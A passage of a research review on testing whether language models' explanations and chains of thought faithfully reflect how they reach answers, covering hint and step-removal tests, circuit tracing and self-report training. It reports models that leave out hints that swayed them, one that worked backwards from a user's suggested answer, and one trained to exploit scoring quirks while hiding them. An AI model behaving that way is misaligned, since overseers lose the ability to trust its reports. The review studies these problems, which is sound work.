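Researchers can reduce the problem by filtering out awkward edits. Ye and colleagues kept a corrupted step only if its length was almost unchanged and the text was not much less probable under the model than before. Editing is harder with commercial models, many of which don't let outsiders change their reasoning. When Han and colleagues put the planted argument into the conversation instead, those models often responded as if the user had written it.

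Models can also change their answers for trivial reasons. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma can be enough, and that the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. An answer that changes after a hint might therefore have changed without it. The study of photographs controlled for this by having the editing software reproduce each picture without removing anything. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned before answering, this alone changed 8.0% of its answers, compared with 13.8% when an object was removed. So when an answer changes after an object is removed, an explanation that doesn't mention the object may not be leaving out a real cause. Every test of this kind should report how often answers change when nothing relevant has changed, and ideally repeat each run several times.

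The opposite problem arises when a step matters but removing it changes nothing. If a reviewer calls a film badly acted, dull and far too long, deleting any one complaint leaves a negative review. A doctor might similarly rely on both exertion and rest when either would have been enough. Basu and Chakraborty call a model's reasoning decorative if it doesn't improve accuracy and removing single steps does no harm, and they find this in most of the general-purpose models on at least some tasks. For DeepSeek-V3.2 on mathematics, however, removing one step changed the answer only 3.6% of the time, although writing out the steps had raised accuracy by 55 points. The reasoning as a whole mattered, but the model could presumably fill in a missing step from the question and the surrounding steps.

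Their own experiment with invented tasks supports this reading. Removing a step changed Claude Opus's answer 3% of the time on reviews with a single cue and 35% of the time on reviews with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. The same model therefore looks ten times more faithful when the evidence is less redundant. Removing steps in groups would help, though the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of steps.

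The tests disagree, which isn't surprising given how many ways they can go wrong. gpt-oss-120b came second of twelve models on the hint test, acknowledging 84.9% of the hints that swayed it, but second from last on RFEval, at 27.5%. Larger models were more faithful in Siegel and colleagues' tests, but size explained almost none of the variation in Young's, and Hase and Potts found no advantage for larger models before training. On RFEval, the larger Qwen3 model did much better than the smaller one, while the larger gpt-oss model did slightly worse. These tests measure different things, and a single faithfulness score for a model would hide that.

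### Leaving something out

A model that follows a hint without mentioning it may still describe the rest of its reasoning accurately. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful, and that any readable explanation has to be incomplete.

They ran the hint test on three small models, and it marked at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful. They then replaced the reasoning in those chains with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one setting 60%, so those answers had depended on the text. They also found that reasoning could carry part of a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to look for arguments for B, and those arguments might then lead it to choose B.

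A model that doesn't mention a hint may still have used the reasons it gives. Researchers can check by removing the facts it cites from the input. Suppose a model diagnoses angina, cites exertion and rest, and doesn't mention that the clinic's name swayed it. If deleting exertion and rest from the note also changes the diagnosis, the model used them, and its explanation is true but incomplete. If only the clinic's name affects the diagnosis, the explanation misreports what produced the answer.

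Another of their arguments is less convincing. They sampled each answer many times and counted how often at least one chain of thought mentioned the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, Gemma-3-4B got close to 90% within 16 attempts, which they take as a sign that its explanations had been incomplete rather than unfaithful. But a model could reach that figure while leaving the professor out of 87% of its attempts, since the chance of at least one mention in 16 would still be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. For hints hidden in metadata or in marks beside the answers, more attempts made little difference.

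The same arithmetic does support the more modest claim that reasoning text can be informative even when it is incomplete. Young cites Bowen Baker and colleagues, who argue that chains of thought can be very useful for catching bad behavior even though they don't exactly mirror the model's computation. If the clinic's name influences a diagnostic model's answers and its reasoning mentions this 13% of the time, a developer who reads the reasoning for 16 affected patients will probably find out, but a doctor who reads it for one patient probably won't.

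## Interventions inside the model, and models built with a known rule

A language model that completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Or it might have learned from so many sentences linking the two cities that it skips Texas. To find out which, researchers have to look at what happens inside the model between the question and the answer. Editing the question won't easily settle it, because replacing Dallas with Oakland would change the answer to Sacramento either way.

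### Swapping Texas for California

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which changes them. These numbers are the model's internal activity, and anyone with full access to the model can read them and overwrite them. A simple internal intervention works like this:

1. Run the model on two inputs, such as the sentence about Dallas and the same sentence about Oakland, and record the activity on each.
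2. Find a component that differs between them, such as the activity that seems to represent the state.
3. Run the Dallas sentence again, but remove that component or replace it with the one from the Oakland sentence.
4. Measure how the answer changes.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. When they suppressed the activity representing Texas and switched on the activity representing California, the model answered "Sacramento". So its answer depended on an intermediate step about the state, although "Texas" appeared in neither the question nor the answer. They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was also using the shortcut.

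### How a model added 36 and 59

Single neurons in a language model usually have several unrelated functions, which makes them hard to interpret. Anthropic's researchers therefore trained a substitute for part of the model, built from up to 30 million "features". A feature often represents one recognizable thing, such as a number ending in 6. For a given question, they draw a graph of which features strengthened or weakened which others, then test the graph by suppressing features in the original model.

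In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used parallel paths. One estimated the sum at around 92. Another used only the last digits and a memorized fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. This procedure gives the right answer as long as the estimate is off by less than 5.

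The interventions mostly fit this account. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the wrong last digit. Suppressing the features for the rough size of the numbers disrupted the estimate but did not affect the last-digit route.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced the answer in this longer conversation too and found the same features at work as before. Suppose a teacher's rationale for the sum has the three steps taught at school:

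| Step | Teacher's rationale | Model's explanation | Traced computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carry the 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Add the tens: 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Estimate the sum at about 92 | No | No | Yes |
| Combine the estimate with the last digit | No | No | Yes |

The model's explanation covers all three of the teacher's steps, so its recall is 100% against the teacher's explanation, but it is only one in three against the traced computation. An accurate description of the traced routes would have scored one in three against the teacher's explanation.

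Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it developed its way of adding during training without anyone describing a method to it. Nisbett and Wilson suspected something similar of people. Many adults who add 36 and 59 at a glance might also recite the school method if asked how they did it.

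This evidence comes from one sum and one small model, so we can't use it to estimate how often models' explanations are wrong. But it shows that a model can write a teacher's reasons without having used them.

The unusual method is a real skill that the model also uses well outside arithmetic questions. The same feature for adding 6 and 9 was active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995, the year volume 36 came out. When the researchers swapped in a feature for adding 9 and 9, the model wrote 1998 instead.

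Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations have since replicated and extended the tracing work, according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research.

### Explanations that a physician might mark alike

Lindsey and colleagues also traced a model's answers to medical questions. In one case, the patient was 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model had to choose one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances and explained that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous blood pressure disorder of pregnancy.

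Features for preeclampsia were active before the model wrote the word. When the researchers suppressed them, the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, which would fit a gallbladder or bile duct problem. The explanation therefore named something that influenced the choice.

Another patient is a 45-year-old man with fatigue, worsening breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model's question was about chest pain. Its explanation was that chest pain could indicate a heart attack, among other things, and that its presence or absence would change how to approach the diagnosis. But the man's symptoms gave only weak input to the features for a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, and Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had compared the possible diagnoses.

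A physician could reasonably give both explanations full marks, but the trace supports the one about preeclampsia and leaves the one about chest pain in doubt.

Tracing can also reveal that a model worked backwards from an answer. In one test, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. According to the trace, it got 0.8 by dividing 4 by 5. The true cosine is about 0.76, so a teacher checking the written steps might have accepted 0.8 as rounding.

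### Concepts that a direct answer and a chain of thought share

Tracing takes a lot of work for each question. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used a quicker test on five open-weight models with up to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered questions from four datasets, once directly and once after a chain of thought. The team kept the questions where the two answers agreed and did the following at each layer:

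1. They recorded the activity at the point where the model gives its answer, in both runs.
2. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activity into features, and treated each feature as a concept.
3. They listed the concepts that were active in both runs.
4. They removed these shared concepts from the direct run and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

If r is the recorded activity and r′ is the same activity without the shared concepts, the score is:

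Δp = P(answer | r) − P(answer | r′)

If the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.15, for example, Δp is 0.65. A large drop means that the direct answer depended on concepts that were also active after the chain of thought. A drop near zero suggests that the reasoning may have been a story told alongside the answer. These are the average drops across layers:

| Model | Logic puzzles (LogiQA) | Science (OpenbookQA) | Easy science (ARC-Easy) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
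|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.145 | 0.275 | 0.371 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.512 | 0.589 | 0.795 | 0.160 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.642 | 0.798 | 0.924 | 0.169 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.197 | 0.282 | 0.479 | 0.124 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.356 | 0.597 | 0.810 | 0.123 |

Overlap barely predicted the size of the drop. On the logic puzzles, Llama's two runs scored 0.91 for internal similarity, where 1 means the same concepts in the same proportions. About 75% of the concepts in its direct run were shared, yet removing them caused a drop of only 0.145. For Qwen3-8B, 61% were shared, and removing them caused a drop of 0.642. Across the experiments, cases with above-median overlap had an above-median drop 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

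The likely reason is that a concept can be active without having much effect on the answer. A model reading a puzzle about Chinese folk art will represent folk art and exam questions in both runs, whichever option it picks. This resembles the family doctors who looked at a patient's family history and then prescribed as they would have anyway. Comparing two sets of internal concepts therefore shares a weakness with comparing a model's text to an expert's, since both count what is present and ignore whether it affected the answer.

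#### What the drop measures

Removing the shared concepts generally had a much larger effect than removing others. For Qwen3-8B on the logic puzzles, removing randomly chosen unshared concepts lowered the probability by about 0.17, compared with 0.64 for the shared ones. Wang and colleagues describe the effects of such controls as close to zero, which understates them. On the easy science questions, removing unshared concepts lowered the probability for Llama by 0.195, about half as much as removing the shared ones. Its direct run had about 5 unshared concepts on average and 13 or 14 shared ones, so the unshared ones seem to have mattered about as much per concept.

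Some of the shared concepts were also generic. When the team repeated the test but left in place any concept shared on more than 90% of a dataset's questions, 87% of the drop remained on average. For Llama on the logic puzzles, only 30% remained, so most of the effect there came from concepts that had little to do with the particular puzzle.

School mathematics produced the smallest drops. Yet when Ye and colleagues corrupted the written steps on problems of this kind, the correct answer lost nearly all its lead in two of their three small models. Both results can be right, because a model may rely heavily on its written steps for a calculation but work quite differently when it has to answer at once. The drop also can't be larger than the probability the model started with, which may be low when it can't work through a sum before answering.

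Δp compares activity at the moment of answering, so it also does not check what the chain of thought says. In their case study, Wang and colleagues found that the written reasoning never mentioned some concepts with large effects. A chain of thought could therefore score well on this test and still leave out something that mattered.

For Llama on the logic puzzles, Δp correlated only about 0.10 with tests that edit the reasoning text, and 0.25 to 0.30 with two methods that alter or trace the model's internals. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the tests are complementary. It could also mean that some of the tests are poor. Nobody can tell which ones without knowing how the model reasoned, and Wang and colleagues accept that no such ground truth exists for ordinary models.

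### Training the rule in

Researchers can get closer to a ground truth by training a model to follow a rule they chose. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condos. Each character had five randomly drawn weights between −100 and 100, for attributes such as ceiling height and how walkable the neighborhood was, and always picked the option with the higher weighted sum.

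Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on 50 choices by each character, without giving them the weights. They then inferred each model's weights from new choices it made. These correlated with the assigned weights at 0.84 and 0.87, confirming that the models had largely learned the rules. In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model to imagine making a choice and report how heavily it was weighing each attribute.

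| What the researchers compared | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original models, with the trained models' weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after training on choices, with the models' own weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reports about preferences nobody had trained in | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same after the training on accurate reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

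Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. If he liked low ceilings and hated being able to walk to the shops, a real estate agent's rationale for choosing a condo would be useless for judging explanations of his choices, because a faithful explanation would look absurd to the agent and one that looked sensible would be false. The original models' reports were almost unrelated to the weights that drove the trained models' choices, which indicates that a standard based on common sense would do very badly.

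For the further training, the researchers showed the models the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlation rose from 0.54 to 0.74, so the reports accounted for about 55% of the variation in the weights, up from about 29%. The trained models' correlation was fairly close to the 0.80 that people averaged in one of the studies of homes.

The training also improved reports about 100 new characters whose preferences the models had to make up. This is encouraging, because developers mostly want explanations of behavior they didn't deliberately put in. But a model's ordinary preferences tend to follow common sense, so it can partly guess them. The training may also have taught the models to use the −100 to 100 scale better, which would raise the correlation without giving them new self-knowledge. Plunkett and colleagues tested only reports about weighted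 choices.

### Accurate reports without looking inward

A model could report its weights accurately without observing how it decides. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this, and *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues it more forcefully. Training on Macbeth's choices might have stored a separate fact, "Macbeth likes low ceilings", which the model retrieves when asked.

An experiment in *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) suggests how this could happen. After Qwen3-8B learned to begin its replies with randomly assigned words, it could often answer questions about what its first word would be, although it had never trained on such questions. The paper attributes this to the model learning to associate its answer to a prompt with questions about that answer.

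As with people, a report from memory can be just as true. But if later training changed Macbeth's choices without changing the stored fact, the model would keep reporting the old weights, with no outward sign that they were wrong.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) followed this up with Qwen3 models, whose internals the researchers could inspect. The models learned to choose according to the assigned weights before they could accurately report the weights they were using. At an early checkpoint of a 32-billion-parameter model, its choices correlated 0.82 with the assigned weights, but its reports correlated only 0.25 with the weights it was using. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

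When the team trained every layer, models of all five sizes learned the choices, but only the largest began to recover accurate reports. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models followed the rule almost perfectly, yet their reports ended up negatively correlated with their own weights, which is worse than random guessing. Atkinson and colleagues can't explain this result.

Where the model stores the preferences seems to be part of the reason. A 14-billion-parameter model failed when the team trained all 40 of its layers, but gave much better reports when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that a model can describe its preferences only if they are stored in layers early enough for its existing language machinery to access them.

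They then tried to identify accurate reporters without reading the reports. They made 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair were trained on the same choices, but only one reported accurately. For every model, they scored how much each newly trained part contributed to choosing and how much to reporting. The similarity between the two sets of scores averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others.

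The two groups overlapped, so the measure can't show whether a particular model's report is accurate. An accurate reporter with low similarity might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a correct confabulator, a model that gives the right answer by an unrelated route. All the accurate reporters were built on the later checkpoint and all the others on the earlier one, so longer training might explain some of the difference between the groups.

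#### Comparing a model with outsiders

Nisbett and Wilson held that people's reports about themselves should be credited to self-observation only if they are more accurate than an outsider's. AI researchers have run similar comparisons, with mixed results. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) had models predict what would happen if researchers altered a model's internal activity. Models trained to predict the effects on themselves did better than other models trained to predict those same effects. But models also did better the more they resembled the model they were explaining, so the advantage may come as much from similarity as from any special access.

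*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, describes a study with a less favorable result. Models judged their own temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's wording is, no better than they judged that of other models.

Training a model to make such predictions doesn't require an expert's rationale, because the results of the interventions provide the correct answers. But the skill may not generalize far. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), researchers trained models to report signals such as the activity of a particular neuron. A model can often guess these from the surrounding text, so the training included cases in which the researchers had altered the signal directly. This made the reports more accurate, and the skill carried over to other positions in the text, but not to neurons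 or layers left out of the training.

### How much a trace explains

Lindsey and colleagues say that tracing gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. Even those traces capture only a small fraction of what the model did.

They also describe the substitute, which can differ from the model it stands in for. In tests on a smaller model, when the original predicted the next word correctly but without much confidence, the largest substitute picked the same word only half the time. To trace a particular prompt, the researchers add a correction that makes the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret the correction. When they altered the same activity in both versions, the effects were similar one layer later but grew less similar in later layers.

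The method also takes as given which parts of the text the model attends to, and for some questions this is what needs explaining. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly picked option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended. The trace led back to option B in the question but did not show how the model had recognized 1945 as the right year.

#### More than one account of the same sum

Suppressing "ends in 6" changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. By that logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, because 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. The two-route account predicts that the last digit will be wrong but not which digit will replace it, so other accounts could fit the same results.

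Ameisen and colleagues discuss another description of how models add, by Kantamneni and Tegmark, in which models represent numbers partly by their remainders, a bit like positions on several clocks, and combine these at the end. The two descriptions seem broadly compatible. Ameisen and colleagues say nothing guarantees that theirs is the simplest way to divide up the computation. Neither description includes carrying the 1, so the model's explanation fails under both. A more detailed explanation might match only one of them.

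Feature labels are also human interpretations. The researchers at first thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it represented adding 6 and 9. They could correct the mistake because they could plot the feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but nobody can plot a feature's activity on every possible case of preeclampsia.

#### Activity the model would never produce

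When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed a feature, they usually set it to the negative of its original value, which goes further than switching it off. On the logic puzzles, Wang and colleagues removed about 60 of Qwen3-8B's 100 active concepts at once. Models may never enter such states when reading normal text, so a changed answer could partly reflect general damage. To check for this, Wang and colleagues removed unshared concepts with about the same total strength. That lowered the probability by only 0.14, so the size of the disturbance can't explain most of the drop.

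A changed answer doesn't show that the removed part was the main cause, either. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit known quirks in the software that scored its answers, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate. The training also penalized the model for mentioning these quirks. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "chocolate". Suppressing the features for the scoring quirks changed the answer to "vegetables", but the trace showed that most of the push toward chocolate came from ordinary cooking features. Training had apparently taught the model to recommend chocolate directly, alongside the more general strategy of seeking high scores.

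#### Known rules and ordinary ones

The soup also shows that a trained-in rule can tell researchers little about the mechanism. They knew exactly what the model had learned to do but still had to look inside to find out how it did it. Macbeth's weights are limited in the same way, because they describe which attributes drive the choices and by how much, as a regression does for a doctor's prescriptions, but not the steps the model goes through. They can therefore serve as an answer key for a report of weights, but not for a chain of thought.

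Macbeth's choices are also unusually simple. Each option is described by five labeled numbers, the rule is a sum, and the models answered without writing any reasoning first. A diagnosis may instead depend on thresholds, combinations of factors, or a detail nobody thought to list, such as the clinic's name.

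## Studies that apply human agreement and causal tests to the same explanations

Comparing a model's reasons with a cardiologist's is easy once the cardiologist has written hers down. Testing whether the model's reasons affected its diagnosis requires extra runs of the model, and sometimes access to its internals. If explanations that do well on the first test usually do well on the second, developers could mostly rely on the first. Several studies have applied both tests to the same explanations, or nearly the same ones.

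### Erasing the words that people highlighted

*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) applied the erasure tests from ERASER to words that people had highlighted in six datasets, as if a model had highlighted them. If human highlights were a gold standard for what models rely on, they should score well on these tests.

They didn't do so reliably. RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, was the most accurate of the four kinds of model tested. Deleting the highlighted words lowered the probability it gave its answer by about 0.3 to 0.5 on average, depending on the dataset. In five of the six datasets, keeping only the highlighted words preserved RoBERTa's answers less well than it preserved the answers of much simpler models. Every model was tested with the same highlights, so the score depends on the model as well as on the annotator.

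Some failures occurred because annotators marked too little text. One person, checking the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, highlighted the evidence but left out the album's title, and the model couldn't reach its answer from the highlighted text alone. Another marked only one of two insults in a Wikipedia comment, so deleting it barely changed the model's output because the other insult remained.

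In other cases the highlights were fine. An annotator had marked the words showing that a man sitting on a couch isn't lying down on it, but the model hadn't learned that sitting rules out lying down, so the highlights scored close to zero for sufficiency.

A model's default answer can also distort the score. One model called a comment harmless unless it saw an attack, and it said the same of a blank page. A friendly comment gives an annotator nothing to highlight, and this empty highlight scored 0.971 out of 1 for sufficiency. Carton and colleagues correct for this with the score S₀ that a blank text would get:

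Normalized sufficiency = (S − S₀) / (1 − S₀)

If some highlights score 0.97 and a blank text scores 0.96, the normalized score is only 0.25. Even the normalized scores kept changing during training after accuracy had leveled off, so a model can apparently come to depend on different words while staying equally accurate.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of identifying which words mattered to a model's answer. One was to ask the model, and the other was to compute them from the model's internals with attribution methods. One such method, saliency, estimates how much a small change in the numbers that represent each word would change the answer.

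They used three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, checking claims against evidence, and identifying a medical occupation from a biography. They scored each selection's agreement with human highlights, then masked the selected words and counted how often the answer changed. These are the results for one model, Mistral-7B, on the sentence pairs, after training on the task:

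| Words masked | Agreement with human highlights (F1) | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.27 | 27% |
| Words the model named when asked | 0.35 | 16% |
| Words with the most attention | 0.42 | 44% |
| Words with the highest saliency | 0.50 | 50% |
| Words people highlighted | 1.00 | 50% |

Human agreement looks like a decent guide here, except for the words the model named, which did worse than random ones in the masking test. This may be partly because models didn't always follow instructions. They sometimes named too few words, or words that weren't in the text, which left less to mask.

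The published figures cover twelve combinations of three models and four ways of selecting words. Across these, the correlation between agreement with people and the share of answers changed by masking is about 0.83 for the sentence pairs and 0.78 for claim checking, but only about 0.25 for the medical biographies. On the biographies, the words Llama-3-8B named matched people's best of all (0.60), yet masking them changed 16% of its answers. Masking the words chosen by an attribution method, which matched at 0.47, changed 19%.

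The agreement and masking scores don't come from exactly the same explanations. Fayyaz and colleagues had the model explain the correct label for the agreement score and its own answer for the masking score. The label and the answer are the same whenever the model is right, which was most of the time after training.

Before training, Mistral was right on 31% of the sentence pairs, about what guessing among three labels would give, and masking every word changed none of its answers. Its saliency highlights still agreed with people's at 0.46, so a reader who saw only that score might wrongly think the model was using the right words.

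In eight of nine cases, once the models had learned the tasks, masking the human highlights changed the models' answers at least as often as masking any of their own selections did. This doesn't contradict the 2020 results, because Fayyaz and colleagues compared human highlights with other selections of similar length, not with a perfect score. A model trained on human labels for short texts is likely to depend on the words that determine the label.

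Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, a study they later revised, reached the opposite result about asking the model. The words models named were generally more faithful than those from attribution methods. But the two studies differ in nearly every respect that could matter:

| | Fayyaz and colleagues | Brandl and Eberle |
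|---|---|---|
| Texts in the masking test | Sentence pairs, claims with evidence, medical biographies | Sentences from film reviews, news articles about forced labor |
| Models | Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, before and after training on each task | Gemma3-12B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, with no extra training |
| Answers tested | All | Correct ones only |
| Masking | One selection, up to the number of words people marked | A growing share of the text |
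| Measure | Share of answers that changed | Fall in the correct answer's lead over the alternative |

The order of masking probably explains a lot. A list of highlighted words has no ranking, so Brandl and Eberle ranked the words from models and people by measured effect, largest first. For attribution methods, they used the methods' own rankings. Suppose a model names ten words and only one of them matters. The procedure masks that word first, so the curve drops steeply even though the model never indicated which word was important. When the researchers masked the model's words in random order, the drop was less pronounced.

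The attribution methods were also at a disadvantage because they often gave their highest scores to formatting, such as the marker that opens the text, which a model needs for processing but which isn't evidence about forced labor. So the second study shows that models can name a set of words that includes some influential ones, but not that they can pick out which ones those are. It also doesn't overturn what the first study found on its own tasks.

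The second study is more informative about disagreement between models and people. Kappa between them was mostly 0.4 to 0.6 on the film reviews, but only 0.12 to 0.17 on news articles about the abuse of vulnerable workers. Yet overall, the words models chose were at least as faithful as those people chose, especially over the first tenth of the text to be masked. Among the most influential words in the articles, those highlighted by people tended to describe workers' experiences, while those chosen by models tended to be figures, places and organizations. A long article contains plenty of evidence, so a model can cite passages that an annotator didn't and still have used them.

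### What a correlation would tell you

Even a strong correlation between agreement and faithfulness could mean several things, depending on what the researchers compared. Suppose two models each diagnose 100 patients, and for every explanation we know whether it matches the expert's and whether it is faithful:

| | Matches the expert | Faithful among these | Doesn't match | Faithful among these |
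|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 64 | 20 | 16 |
| Model B | 40 | 16 | 60 | 24 |

Model A matches the expert more often than the other model, and more of its explanations are faithful (80% against 40%). A hospital choosing between the two could therefore use the match rate as a guide. But a match doesn't help a doctor judge whether one of model A's explanations is faithful, because 80% of them are faithful whether or not they match the expert's. If researchers pooled all 200 explanations from both models, 67% of the matching ones would be faithful and 50% of the others, and they might wrongly conclude that a match is evidence about the individual explanation.

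A correlation between human agreement and causal test results helps a doctor only if it holds across a single model's cases. Even then, differences in difficulty could produce it. A model may cite the textbook reasons and use them when a patient has textbook angina, but do neither when the case is hard. Researchers would need to compare cases of similar difficulty, since the doctor mostly needs help with the hard ones.

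The most direct test compares the effects of shared and unshared reasons within one case. Suppose the model's explanation cites exertion, which the cardiologist also cites, and the patient's age, which she doesn't. Researchers can remove each from the input in turn and measure how much the model's answer changes. If the shared reasons consistently have more effect, her list helps identify what the answer depended on. Fayyaz and colleagues did something close to this by masking human highlights and then random words in the same sentences, but they reported averages across cases.

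*LExT*, by Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025), compares six models' scores on two medical datasets, one about treating pain (QPain) and one about research questions (PubMedQA). All six models were fairly small, and three had extra medical training.

| Model | Plausibility, QPain | Faithfulness, QPain | Plausibility, PubMedQA | Faithfulness, PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomistral | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
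| Meditron | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| MMed-Llama3 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Llama3 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Gemma | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Phi3.5 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.28 |

The correlation between the two scores is about 0.37 on QPain and 0.79 on PubMedQA. With only six models, both are compatible with no relationship. Gemma's plausibility was nearly the same on both datasets, but its faithfulness was 0.23 on one and 0.65 on the other.

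I would not put much weight on either number, because of how the scores are built.

Half of the plausibility score is consistency, which measures how little the similarity between the model's explanation and the expert's varies when the model answers again. A model whose explanations are equally unlike the expert's every time gets nearly full marks for consistency, and every model scored above 0.96 on it.

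The faithfulness score is only loosely causal. One part tests whether the model's explanation contains the answers to questions that another model wrote from it, which doesn't show what produced the diagnosis. A second part rewrites the explanation to support the opposite answer and gives credit if the model switches. This shows whether the model follows an argument it is given, but its original answer might not have depended on the original argument. A third part removes key words and gives credit if the model replies that it doesn't know. Meditron did fairly well on this part on QPain, which Shailya and colleagues attribute to its habit of saying "Unknown" by default.

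They combine the plausibility and faithfulness scores by taking their harmonic mean, as F1 does with precision and recall. This is better than a plain average, but a buyer still can't tell whether a combined score of 0.36 means the explanations are implausible or unfaithful.

### Training on human rationales

Developers might train models on human rationales in the hope of making agreement with humans more informative. Carton and colleagues tried a simple version of this, training and testing RoBERTa on only the words people had highlighted. They also trained a model on full texts and tested it on only the highlighted words. In four of six datasets, at least one of these models was more accurate than a model trained and tested on full texts.

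As with the two-part systems in ERASER, this guarantees a kind of faithfulness. But the selection of words can give away the answer. In the Wikipedia dataset, annotators highlighted about 35% of a comment that contained an attack and less than 5% of a harmless one, so a model could do quite well just by checking whether any text was highlighted. If developers replaced the annotators with a component trained to imitate them, that component would in effect decide whether a comment was an attack, and its highlights wouldn't show how it made that decision.

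Fayyaz and colleagues trained their models on labels alone, without human highlights, and this often raised both human agreement and measured faithfulness for the attribution methods. On the sentence pairs, agreement for Llama-2's saliency highlights rose from 0.35 to 0.47, and the share of answers that changed when the highlighted words were masked rose from 2% to 47%. For the words that Llama-3 named when asked, agreement fell from 0.43 to 0.30, while the share of changed answers rose from 15% to 22%. So training can make a model's highlights less like a person's and, by this test, more faithful.

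Neither experiment shows whether training on human rationales makes explanations more faithful, because the first measured accuracy and the second didn't train on rationales. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on labels and another on the same labels plus human rationales, then run the same erasure and hint tests on both. If the second copy's explanations matched human rationales more closely but still left out hints it had used, the training would have improved how the explanations read but not their faithfulness.

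### Readers who tried to pick the step that mattered

People can also read a chain of thought and say which steps they think the model used. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) compared such judgments with the results of removing steps, in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They used reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 school mathematics problems. For each question:

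1. They picked a target sentence in the model's reasoning.
2. They removed one earlier sentence, kept the rest, and had the model write the target sentence again.
3. If the new sentence meant something quite different, they counted the removed sentence as a cause.
4. They showed participants four earlier sentences, exactly one of them a cause, and asked which it was. Participants also saw how the new sentence began.

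Eighty people answered 50 questions each and got 29% right, against 25% by chance. Nobody got more than 48%. Participants got 37.8% right on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9%, slightly below chance, on Qwen's.

Agreement between participants didn't help much. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence. The introduction and results say these majority choices were right 40% of the time, or on 10 questions. The abstract gives 42%, which can't be right for these questions because 42% of 25 is 10.5. Random guessing would get 10 or more right about 7% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the majority did better than guessing.

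#### The sprint problem

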